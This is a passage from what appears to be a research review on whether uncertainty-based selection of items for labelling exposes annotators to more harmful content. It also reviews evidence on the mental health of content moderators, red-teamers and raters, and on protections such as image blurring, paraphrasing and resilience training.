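The argument is sound if the alternative is to label everything, but a developer could also label a small random sample, which is almost as efficient. In the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, random selection needed 100 to 150 more labels than the uncertainty rule to reach the same 90% mark. The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which pool. The uncertainty rule therefore reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.9.

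Whether annotators read more or less harmful material in total depends on how this factor compares with the enrichment factor. Suppose random selection needs N labels and a share h of them are harmful. A rule with label-saving factor s and enrichment factor e needs N/s labels, of which a share e × h are harmful. The totals are:

Random selection: N × h

Selection rule: (N / s) × (e × h) = N × h × (e / s)

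Total exposure therefore falls only if the label-saving factor is greater than the enrichment factor. In the Wikipedia pool, where 5% of texts were abusive, the label-saving factor was at most 1.7, so exposure would have fallen only if less than about 8% of the selected texts were abusive. That share moved toward 50%, so the rule very probably exposed annotators to more abuse than random selection would have.

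OpenAI's shares show how large a saving it can take. Suppose random selection needs 100,000 labels.

| Label-saving factor | Labels needed | Harmful items among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100,000 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 11.8 | 8,500 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

If a selection rule halved the number of labels needed, annotators would read nearly six times as much harmful material. They would read less of it only if the rule reduced the number of labels by a factor of more than about 11.8. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI didn't publish how much its rule reduced labelling. It trained its two classifiers on equal numbers of labels, which shows that one did better but not how many more random labels the other would have needed to match it. For comparison, Melo and colleagues measured a reduction in human preference labels by a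 factor of between 1.5 and 3.1.

### Harm per shift

When we count the total, we assume a harmful text does the same damage whenever someone reads it. Kirk and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat a small reduction for many people and a large reduction for a few as equally good. They also acknowledge that the texts a model is uncertain about may be more harmful or take longer to label, which a simulation with existing labels can't show.

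If an annotator gets through 300 texts in a shift, OpenAI's shares imply about 10 harmful texts under random selection and 120 under the active strategy. A larger label saving would mean fewer shifts, but each would still contain as many harmful texts. At the break-even point, the same 3,400 harmful texts are spread over 28 shifts instead of 333. This higher density probably makes the work harder to bear, because annotators have fewer harmless texts to give them a break between harmful ones, but neither OpenAI's experiment nor the one by Kirk and colleagues tested this. In a survey in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), about 62% of annotators said that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it, but the survey didn't compare different densities.

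A queue with very little harmful content also causes problems. In *Enhancing User Safety*, a Google paper on offensive search advertisements, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) note that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is inoffensive. The team therefore searched for borderline ads that resembled known offensive ones. People labelled several thousand of these, and a model trained on human labels then labelled millions more. The raters' difficulty is a good reason to raise the share of harmful content somewhat, though not necessarily to 40%.

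### Unsafe advertisements at Google

Another Google project seems to clear the break-even point easily. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for classifying ads that break policy, with clickbait as the example. A language model first labels ads as clickbait or benign. The system then clusters the ads under each label and, where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. Human experts judge these boundary cases, the model trains on their judgments, and the cycle repeats.

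The experiments compared this method with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, of which roughly 5% were positive, meaning the ad broke the policy. Experts judged about 650 ads for an easier task and 400 for a harder one, including those set aside for evaluation, and around 40% were positive. The share of violating ads was therefore eight times higher in the expert sets (an enrichment factor of 8), but their number was much lower, between 160 and 260 per task instead of about 5,000. Pairs of experts rated the ads, so experts read violating ads at most about 520 times per task. The larger of two small Gemini models agreed with experts 55–65% more closely after training with this method than after training on the crowdsourced labels, while the smaller model did about equally well with both.

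However, better labels might explain most of the reduction in exposure. The crowdsourced labels were much less reliable than the expert ones, and Krause and Chang did not test a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels. The selection method may still have mattered, because a random sample of 400 ads would contain only about 20 violations, perhaps too few to learn from. The result shows that a small, carefully labelled set can reduce total exposure even when it has a high density of violations, but not how much of the reduction comes from choosing boundary cases. Clickbait also distresses hardly anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about the burden of more disturbing material.

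### Filtering before selection

Developers can also concentrate harmful material before any selection rule runs. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, began with 277,902 German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. A language model filtered these down to 25,974 comments about immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of them hostile to immigrants. It also checked 500 of the discarded comments and labelled none hostile. If the other discarded comments contained no hostility either, about 2% of the original comments were hostile, and the filter alone had an enrichment factor of nearly 11.

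Hakimi and colleagues then tested four selection rules, two based on uncertainty and two on variety. None reliably beat random selection, whether people or language models supplied the labels. They suggest that the filter had already provided the benefit these rules were meant to add, and caution that the finding may not apply to an unfiltered pool. In a pool like theirs, with a label-saving factor close to 1, a rule that concentrated hostile comments further would expose annotators to more of them while saving almost no labels.

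Labelling comments with GPT-5.2 avoids most of this exposure. It labelled the whole filtered pool for $28, and on three of the four language models tested, classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. People still had to read hostile comments to produce the test set.

### From moderation to preferences

Nobody appears to have measured how much harmful material a selection rule sends to annotators in preference collection. The experiments report win rates, accuracy and label counts, and most of the recent ones use an AI judge or a simulator. Melikidze and colleagues mention biased judges, reward hacking and misuse in their impact statement, but not what annotators have to read. Researchers who already have a log of selected and random comparisons could easily fill part of this gap by running a moderation classifier over both and reporting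 the enrichment factor, without asking anyone to read the text.

OpenAI's figure of 11.8 comes from a moderation classifier, so it is a poor guess at the enrichment factor for a reward model. The classifier predicts whether a text is harmful, so the texts it is uncertain about are possibly harmful almost by definition. A reward model predicts which of two responses people prefer, and its uncertainty can be just as high for two limericks. If annotators nearly always prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions, a reward model will soon predict that preference confidently, and the rule will stop selecting such comparisons. The enrichment factor could then fall below 1. It would rise above 1 if dangerous prompts were unfamiliar to the reward model, or if annotators disagreed about when a refusal was justified and the rule didn't distinguish ambiguity from epistemic uncertainty. Either outcome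 is plausible, and the same system could shift from one to the other as it learned.

Even a rule that chooses only the responses, like the one Asghari and colleagues use, could expose annotators to more harmful text. Suppose the language model writes sixteen responses to a dangerous request, and two comply while fourteen refuse. A random pair includes at least one compliant response in 29 of 120 cases, or 24%. A rule that always paired a refusal with a compliant response would show one every time, about four times as often. If only one of the sixteen complied, the factor would be 8. On these assumptions, this factor grows as the model gets safer, because compliant responses become rarer in random pairs but the rule still includes one in every pair. The savings in earlier work, which Asghari and colleagues put at a factor of 2 to 5, may or may not be enough to offset this.

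When developers deliberately collect prompts to test harmlessness, a selection rule can multiply the share of harmful items by less, because the enrichment factor can't exceed 1 divided by their share of the pool. If half the prompts are harmful, the rule can at most double their share, and if all of them are, it can't raise the share. It can still favour the more disturbing requests, but most of the exposure comes from the decision to collect such prompts.

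Exposure to harmful content can be serious enough to limit data collection. For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind researchers paid annotators to try to make a dialogue agent called Sparrow break specific rules. They collected less data for some rules to protect the annotators' well-being. Training did not reduce violations of several of those rules, including the ones against stereotypes and insults, and the researchers suggest that the shortage of data may be one cause. The annotators were exposed to this content because they were told to provoke the agent, not because of a selection rule. But a selection rule that sent annotators more harmful content would worsen the conflict between protecting them and training a safer model.

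### Scenarios invented for labelling

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system called ReQueST that invents the situations people judge, in their case for simulated control tasks. It learns how an environment behaves, imagines sequences of events in it and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each imagined sequence τ maximises

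J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how strongly the system favours realistic sequences. J stands for one of four goals, and every round produces one query for each. They are the greatest disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, and the greatest difference from earlier queries.

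ReQueST searches for uncertain behavior separately from low-reward behavior, and the uncertain queries were borderline cases while the low-reward ones were plainly unsafe. In a car-racing game, the most uncertain sequences showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down, while those with the lowest predicted reward showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. In a navigation task with a trap to avoid, the uncertain queries clustered around the borders of the trap and the goal, and the low-reward queries clustered inside the trap.

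The method is designed to learn about danger without causing any. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state although the agent hadn't visited one during training, and the trained agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with the baseline methods failed 75% of the time. These labels came from simulated users, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later applied ReQueST with real people and cut unsafe behaviour about tenfold compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

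Looking at a cartoon car in the grass is harmless, but a version of ReQueST for language models would be less so, because it would write the responses with the lowest predicted reward and ask people to confirm that they were bad. If it kept ReQueST's equal mix of goals, about a quarter of the queries would be the worst text the system could produce. Developers could drop those queries and keep the uncertain ones. That would not have hurt performance in the navigation task, but in the racing game, where unsafe states were rare unless the system looked for them, dropping the low-reward queries hurt performance more than dropping any other kind.

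## What does repeated exposure do to the people who do this work?

Sending annotators more harmful material matters only if reading it harms them. The best figures are for content moderators, who review flagged posts, images and videos and decide whether a platform should remove them. Many moderators are distressed, and those who see upsetting material every day report more distress than those who see it less often. Researchers know much less about red-teamers, who look for a model's faults by trying to make it produce harmful output, and very little about preference annotators.

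### Content moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Most respondents were men, most worked in Asia, and their average age was 30. About three quarters had seen hate speech at work and a third had seen child sexual abuse material.

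The survey included three main measures of mental health. CORE-10 has ten questions about anxiety, depression and other signs of distress over the past week, and is scored from 0 to 40. A second questionnaire measures secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering, such as intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and a growing distrust of others. The third measures general wellbeing.

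The moderators' distress scores averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a general-population sample that Spence and DeMarco cite. About 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. About 29% had low wellbeing.

Moderators also reported how often they saw content they found distressing: 29% said every day, and 44% said less than once a month or never. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, those with daily exposure scored 4.5 points higher on distress than those with weekly or monthly exposure, and 4.7 points higher than those with rarer or no exposure. On secondary trauma, scored from 17 to 85, the differences were 8.7 and 8.9 points. General wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups.

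Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but their figures don't seem to change steadily with exposure. The weekly-or-monthly group and the rarer group differed by only about 0.2 points on either scale. If that pattern is real, going from occasional to daily exposure makes a large difference, while going from rare to occasional exposure makes almost none. The confidence intervals are wide, though (0.6 to 8.4 points for the first distress comparison), so the study can't establish exactly how the effect varies with exposure.

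Moderators' distress also varied with their coping style. Those who dealt with problems directly reported less distress, and those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, reported more. The paper is inconsistent about emotion-focused coping, which includes seeking support from others, linking it to lower distress in one sentence and higher distress in the next.

The study replicated an earlier survey by Spence and others, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, which found higher distress. In the earlier survey, 34.6% of the 188 moderators who completed CORE-10 scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 6.9% in the healthy range. In the replication, 24.4% scored in each range. In both studies, daily exposure was associated with more distress and secondary trauma, though the earlier survey compared it with exposure less than once a month. Neither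 study found a significant relationship between daily exposure and wellbeing.

The earlier survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of moderators. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly cites the figure as 93.1%, which is the share who scored outside the healthy range and includes everyone with low or mild distress.

### What these surveys can establish

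Both surveys are cross-sectional (each person was questioned once), so they can show that daily exposure and distress are correlated, but not which came first. Exposure might cause distress, but people who are already distressed might also find more of the same content upsetting, and so report more frequent exposure. The replication is especially open to this problem because it counted content that moderators themselves found distressing. The earlier survey's wording, things "the average person might find upsetting", is a little better but still relied on each moderator's judgement.

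Who answers a survey also affects the results. The earlier survey recruited moderators through social media and professional networks and asked them to pass it on to colleagues. Moderators whose work had hurt them may have been more willing to take part, and nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation. The replication largely solved this problem by reaching 80% of one company's moderators. That may be why it found less distress, although the two groups also differed in age, sex, location and time in the job. The company doesn't allow the data to be shared, so other researchers can't check the analysis.

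A survey of current staff misses moderators who have already quit, even if everyone responds. If the people who suffer most leave soonest, it will understate the harm. But some of the distress may have little to do with harmful content. Of the 89 moderators in the replication who had moved from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing. Their old job, answering questions from players, exposed them to less disturbing material but was apparently no easier for many of them.

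The earlier survey also tested whether working conditions explained the link between exposure and distress or secondary trauma. When its analysis adjusted for supportive colleagues, feedback on how the work helped users, and guilt about taking breaks, exposure no longer had a statistically significant relationship with either. The paper concludes that the work environment can protect moderators. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that exposure is harmless. The paper acknowledges that guilt about breaks could be a symptom of distress. Adjusting for a symptom can hide the effect of whatever caused it.

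### Clinical interviews

For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators in countries including India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content and reported about 13 intrusive memories of it in the previous two weeks. About 26% scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48% scored above the threshold for depression. Because questionnaires can't diagnose an illness, the researchers added clinical interviews for part of the study.

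The researchers then interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people who worked in data labelling or technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The international figure of 26% may therefore be several times higher than the share a clinician would diagnose, although a sample of 19 is too small for a reliable correction.

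Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms in the interviews than the comparison group, averaging 5.6 out of 80 compared with 0.04. But the interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified, because the standard American diagnostic manual counts repeated exposure to disturbing material at work as a qualifying trauma. Only one of the 26 people in the comparison group qualified, and that person's score of 1 produced the group's average of 0.04. The difference between the groups therefore partly reflects who was eligible for a score.

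The paper's most striking claim is that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. A ratio to zero is meaningless without a statistical adjustment. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly. Moderators were also about twice as likely to have had major depression in the past (11 of 19, compared with 7 of 26), but the study didn't assess anyone before they started moderating, so those episodes could have come before the job.

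In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression. This may not contradict the findings on daily exposure, because the studies measured different things. Spence and DeMarco compared people who saw distressing content on different numbers of days, while nearly everyone in Gauthier and colleagues' samples handled it routinely, typically for about four hours a day or less, a narrow range that makes an effect of hours difficult to detect. Employers who capped exposure may also have prevented the cases that would have revealed an effect.

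Other factors predicted symptoms better, including stress, avoidant coping and negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Some of these are so close to the symptoms of depression that we can learn little from them about its cause. The finding on workplace culture is more useful. In both samples, moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness were more depressed, although a depressed person may also judge an employer more harshly.

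Better measurement of workers' mental health would help, particularly in the countries where companies send much of this work. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, examined 143 studies that tested psychological measures in related occupations and identified 12 that researchers could adapt for people who review content. They found serious gaps in testing in regions where the work is common. They also report that Kenya has 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people and India 0.4, so many workers will struggle to get the diagnosis or treatment they need.

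### Red-teamers

Red-teamers help to make the harmful material they judge, whereas moderators judge material that someone else made. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how a red-teamer takes on the persona of someone dangerous, such as a harasser or a trafficker, plans how that person might misuse the system, then judges how harmful the output is. The job can require researching how real extremist groups behave. Red-teamers succeed by finding worse and worse material, so people who are good at the job may see more of it.

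Pendse and colleagues call this work "interactional labor" and argue that active participation creates risks that reading alone does not. The main risk is moral injury, lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Gillespie and colleagues add a possible "loss of self", which researchers have described in undercover police officers who regularly break rules for a good cause.

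These are reasonable concerns, but both papers argue mostly by analogy. Pendse and colleagues point to higher rates of PTSD symptoms among American veterans who killed people in war, and among slaughterhouse workers. Red-teamers, however, hurt nobody and know they are talking to a machine. Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the character wasn't real. These signs were weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text. This makes some stress from red-teaming plausible, but stress during an experiment is very different from an injury that lasts for months. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

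Some direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of them did other content work too. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used in them, then share it with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that red-teamers who were better at making a model produce harmful output could feel worse about themselves for it.

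The source of the prompts also seemed to matter. One red-teamer liked working from a prepared list because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". If this is common, writing harmful prompts adds a burden that preference annotators avoid when they judge responses to other people's prompts.

Across all three kinds of work, sleep was "fair" to "good" on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. But people who worked with this content for more hours a week tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.36), as did people who worked with it for longer without a break (0.43). Unbroken working time could account for about 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Red-teamers typically worked for about an hour and a half without a break, compared with three and a half hours across the whole survey, which may have partly protected them.

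Zhang and colleagues later presented a list of eleven challenges to 14 workers in two workshops. Moral injury from harmful content was among the three that participants were least inclined to call accurate. This is only weak evidence against the idea that red-teaming causes moral injury, because most participants were moderators, annotators or designers, and only one described their role as AI testing. But it suggests that moral injury may be a less common complaint in content work than its prominence in the literature implies. Participants agreed more readily that the work caused psychological and physical symptoms and that employers measured productivity and exposure poorly.

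Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured red-teamers' feelings before and after the work. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able than those of prestigious universities in Seoul. For 45 minutes, participants tried to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to repeat that stereotype, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded.

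Distress and negative emotions each rose on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. Participants became more conscious of the stigma against their group, and their esteem for the group fell. Five of the 20 had reactions that concerned the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Yet positive emotions and individual self-esteem did not change significantly, and 14 participants said the session was too short.

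The study shows that text alone can upset people within an hour, at least when it attacks a group they belong to. It doesn't show how much of the distress came from the content, because no control group did an equally difficult task with harmless text, and negative emotions rose more among participants who found the task more frustrating. It also doesn't show whether the distress lasted, because participants completed the second questionnaire immediately after the session. Kim and colleagues excluded seven volunteers with signs of severe stress, which may have made the reactions milder than they would be in an unscreened group.

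### The people who read Anthropic's attacks

People often cite a study by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that red-teamers can enjoy their work. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), about 300 crowdworkers tried to make language models behave badly. The researchers later asked workers how strongly their tasks had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

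| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Alert | 1.02 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Nervous | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

In a survey of people who reviewed transcripts of red-teaming attacks, negative feelings were weak, and some workers wrote that the tasks were fun. Pendse and colleagues cite this as a case where red-teamers felt positively about their work, but the survey did not include the attackers. The survey is more relevant to preference annotation, because the reviewers read and judged text without having to provoke the model.

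The evidence is limited even for reviewers. Ganguli and colleagues received 49 responses from 15 people, so some people's answers counted several times. They sent the survey through a chat channel where the workers also talked to the research team, and responses were irregular. People who disliked the task may have answered less often or stopped reviewing. The reviewers also had good conditions, including pay of at least $20 an hour, no quotas and the option to skip a transcript after a preview.

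Ganguli and colleagues treated reviewing as potentially riskier than attacking, and gave it only to workers they knew better. This seems to contradict the argument that making harmful content is worse than reading it. Control may explain the difference. Anthropic told attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and let them choose their topics, so someone who couldn't bear to read about child abuse could attack the model on another subject. Reviewers received whatever the attackers had produced, and their main protection was a preview. No study has compared the two tasks directly, so it is unclear whether writing or reading is harder on people.

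### Preference annotators and other raters

None of these studies measured the mental health of preference annotators as a separate group. The closest figures come from people who rated model output for DeepMind.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 62% of annotators said rating toxic text was worse for their wellbeing than similar tasks, and nearly half of those said it was much worse. Another 26% of all annotators saw no difference, and 11% said it affected them less. Most annotators answered the question several times, about every two and three quarter hours. These figures use each person's most negative answer, so the average session was probably easier than they suggest.

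Data labellers may be under strain even without much harmful content. In Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group of data labellers and technical support workers, 31% scored above the questionnaire's threshold for depression, and half reported at least moderate physical symptoms such as headaches or stomach problems. In the same group, 38% drank at hazardous levels, compared with 11% of moderators. Some of this probably reflects the pressures of customer service, and some of the data came from the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute all of labellers' distress to what they read.

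Court cases are another kind of evidence, but the main ones concern moderation. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was work-related, and Meta's settlement of a case accusing it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury. Gonzalez and Matias report that companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD. Unlike a survey, a ruling can establish that work caused one person's illness, but it can't show how common such illness is. A settlement leaves the question of cause undecided. These cases also involved platform content, often images and videos, so they don't show how comparing two chatbot responses affects people.

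Confidentiality makes evidence about annotators harder to obtain. Non-disclosure agreements have long discouraged moderators from speaking publicly about their working conditions, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that they could do the same to red-teamers. They also criticise organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapist, since people may avoid therapy out of stigma or fear of losing work.

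### From these jobs to uncertain comparisons

None of the studies shows that an algorithm picked items because a model was unsure about them.

| Study | Work | How the items reached people |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | Moderation | Reports from users or automated systems |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Moderation, with a comparison group | Flags for possible removal |
| Kim and colleagues | Red-teaming | Participants' own prompts |
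| Ganguli and colleagues | Review of red-team transcripts | Attacks by crowdworkers |
| *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* | Toxicity rating | Text generated by language models |

Automated flagging most resembles uncertainty-seeking selection because it can use a classifier's score, but it flags items because they are probably harmful, not because their labels are uncertain. Any conclusion about how uncertainty-seeking queries affect annotators must therefore be inferred from the experiences of moderators, red-teamers and raters.

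The inference is strongest for frequency. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 is distressing and an annotator judges 100 a day. The annotator would see a distressing one about every two working weeks under random selection, but about one a day with an enrichment factor of 10. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, that increase would move the annotator from the group with monthly or weekly exposure to the group with clearly higher distress. If exposure causes that distress, a selection rule could harm annotators even though 99% of the comparisons were still not distressing.

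The same survey is much less informative about pools that already contain a lot of harmful material. It asks only how often people see distressing content, so the 10 and 120 harmful texts per shift implied by OpenAI's moderation data would both count as daily exposure. Seeing 120 is probably worse, but the moderator studies don't estimate how much worse.

The inference that unpredictability makes exposure worse is weaker. The questions picked by a selection rule change as the model learns, so an annotator might judge recipes for a week and then face a run of questions about suicide. Someone who expects such questions can prepare for them or decline the job. Ganguli and colleagues' caution about reviewers and the warnings that red-teaming projects give participants are both based on the assumption that surprise makes exposure worse. That assumption is sensible, but none of these studies compared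 a predictable stream of harmful content with an unpredictable one.

Borderline cases could be more or less upsetting for annotators than clear ones. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide on an item, which is enough to recognise plain abuse. A close choice between two responses about self-harm takes longer because the annotator has to read both carefully, perhaps more than once, which makes it harder to skim past upsetting details. Zhang and colleagues' finding on sleep suggests that time spent with harmful material matters, especially without breaks. But borderline material is often milder, as it was in the ReQueST experiments. An annotator might find ten ambiguous insults less upsetting than one graphic description of torture.

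The comparison format might also add a moral burden. When both responses are harmful, an annotator may have to choose the better one, knowing the choice will help train a model. Someone asked which of two racist jokes is better could reasonably feel complicit. This is speculation, though some red-teamers describe something similar. An option to reject both responses might remove the problem.

Researchers could test most of these inferences with a fairly simple experiment. In a labelling project that would go ahead anyway, they could randomly assign each annotator either a queue chosen by uncertainty or a random sample from the same pool. They would measure distress before the project, during it and some months later, and record how many harmful items each person read and for how long. Comparing the two groups would show whether the selection rule affected distress, and the reading records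 would help show whether the amount of harmful material explained any difference.

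## Which protections for annotators have been tested?

Most controlled experiments on protecting people from disturbing content have tested altering the material to make it easier to look at. A large experiment published in 2026 found no benefit from this. One employer has followed its own moderators through a resilience programme, but without a comparison group. Warnings and skip buttons are common, but there is little evidence of what they achieve. Penalising harmful items in the selection rule would deal with the problem at its source, but this is still only an idea.

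### Altering the material

Blurring hides upsetting detail while leaving enough of an image for a moderator to judge it. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) designed experiments with crowdworkers to find out how little of an image reviewers could see and still identify it correctly. Facebook now lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey.

*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early studies. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan had professional moderators review unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Positive feelings rose among the 76 who got greyscale images and fell among the 37 who got blurred ones, which they found frustrating. Negative feelings didn't change in either group. In a 2020 experiment by Das,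 Dang and Lease, people who could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive afterwards than people who saw unblurred images, but people with a fixed blur did not.

The moderators in the 2019 study had all seen unaltered images first, so they may have expected the altered ones to be easier. Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning 309 American crowdworkers to see 32 images either in their original form, blurred or in greyscale. Most of the images were disturbing, and participants decided whether each one broke Facebook's rules. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind.

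Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups, and the number of intrusive memories didn't differ significantly. The mood and anxiety results were roughly 20 times more likely if altering the images had no effect than if it had one, which is much stronger evidence of no effect than failing to find a difference.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose unaltered images, and half of them said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurred or grey images mostly believed this had reduced the images' impact, but their mood worsened about as much as everyone else's, so workers' opinions of a protection are evidently a poor guide to whether it works. The same people also rated their intrusive memories as more distressing. Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that more sensitive people chose the altered images.

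Altering the images barely affected accuracy. On average, people recognised between 13.4 and 13.7 of 14 clear violations in every format. But the researchers had picked those 14 because people recognised them in every format, and they excluded anyone who missed more than three. A heavier blur might protect people better but cause more mistakes. Few participants had worked as moderators, and the study measured only immediate effects.

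Most preference comparisons are text, and blurring text hides what the annotator has to read. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried the nearest equivalent to blurring. Eighty Korean speakers, in four groups of 20, played moderators at a fictional news site and judged 100 real comments, half of them hate speech. One group saw the comments as written, one saw them with the target of the abuse covered up, and one saw them with the offensive phrases reworded more mildly. The fourth group got both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

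All four groups felt worse and more tired by the end, with no significant difference between them. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80%, but the whole set took 26 minutes with paraphrases and 18 without. Three quarters of the paraphrasing group still said the feature had protected them. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The changes also lowered the average rating of how hateful the comments were, from 3.9 out of 5 to about 3.6. This matters a great deal in a preference comparison, where the wording is part of what the annotator judges, though it may not matter to a moderator who only has to decide whether to delete a comment. If software softens an insulting response before the annotator sees it, the annotator judges a response the model never wrote, and the reward model may learn that the insult was acceptable.

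### Supporting the worker

Training tries to help people cope with the material without changing it. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs through its resilience programme. TaskUs also employed the researchers, although they didn't deliver the sessions. During paid time in their shifts, moderators used role play, games and discussion to practise skills such as calming the nervous system. Attendance was 80–90%.

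Moderators answered questionnaires after about two, eight and fourteen months in the job. Their average secondary trauma scores were 21.1, 21.5 and 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Between the first and last surveys, burnout rose by about 1 point and satisfaction from helping people fell by about 1.5. Both changes were small but statistically significant. Savio and colleagues interpret the steady trauma scores as a protective effect, but acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions without a control group.

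The concession is right, because the scores might have stayed steady anyway. TaskUs screens applicants for their ability to cope with the work. Moderators had been in the job for an average of two months before the first survey, which was too late to show any harm done in the first weeks. The surveys spanned 18 months but covered only about 11 months of a typical moderator's employment.

Missing responses also make the results look steadier. Only 131 of the 311 people completed the last survey, and the published averages imply that the other 180 had started with higher trauma scores, about 21.8 compared with 20.2. Some may have quit, some had joined too late, and some may not have answered. Among the 131, the average trauma score rose from 20.2 to 21.2, which was not statistically significant but was a larger change than the full sample suggests.

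Perceived stress is harder to interpret. The average rose from 12.0 to 15.1 on a 40-point scale, from the low range to the moderate one. But TaskUs added the stress questionnaire partway through, so nobody had scores from both the first and last surveys, and the researchers couldn't test the change.

Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny a control group the training. This assumes the training works, which a trial would test. An employer could start different teams on different dates, or compare two programmes, as Savio and colleagues suggest.

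Pleasant distractions have also had mixed results. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which videos of scenery and baby animals reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. They also cite work by Cook and colleagues, who found no benefit from cute and relaxing pictures during breaks from moderating abusive text. According to Savio and colleagues, experienced moderators in Cook's study reported more stress.

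Pendse and colleagues propose protecting red-teamers with practices from other professions, but they don't test these practices on red-teamers. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role, for example, and researchers have advised managers of social workers to give each person a varied caseload. A varied caseload would be easy to arrange in preference collection by mixing randomly chosen comparisons into an uncertainty-seeking queue. This would use some of the label budget but give annotators more harmless items between the disturbing ones. In late 2025, Gauthier and colleagues were still calling for trials of organisational and software changes, including changes that adapt the pace of work.

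### Letting people refuse

A content warning lets people decline a task before reading any of it. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a paper on disclosing risks to crowdworkers, notes that Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, stresses the importance of these warnings to researchers and advises participants on how to interpret them.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Rachel Sawyer, a "generalist rater" on contract for Google, told the Guardian that distressing content came without a warning or a consent form, and that neither the job title nor the description had mentioned content moderation. This is one person's account. A selection rule would make it harder for even a careful employer to write an accurate warning, because the mix of topics changes as the model learns.

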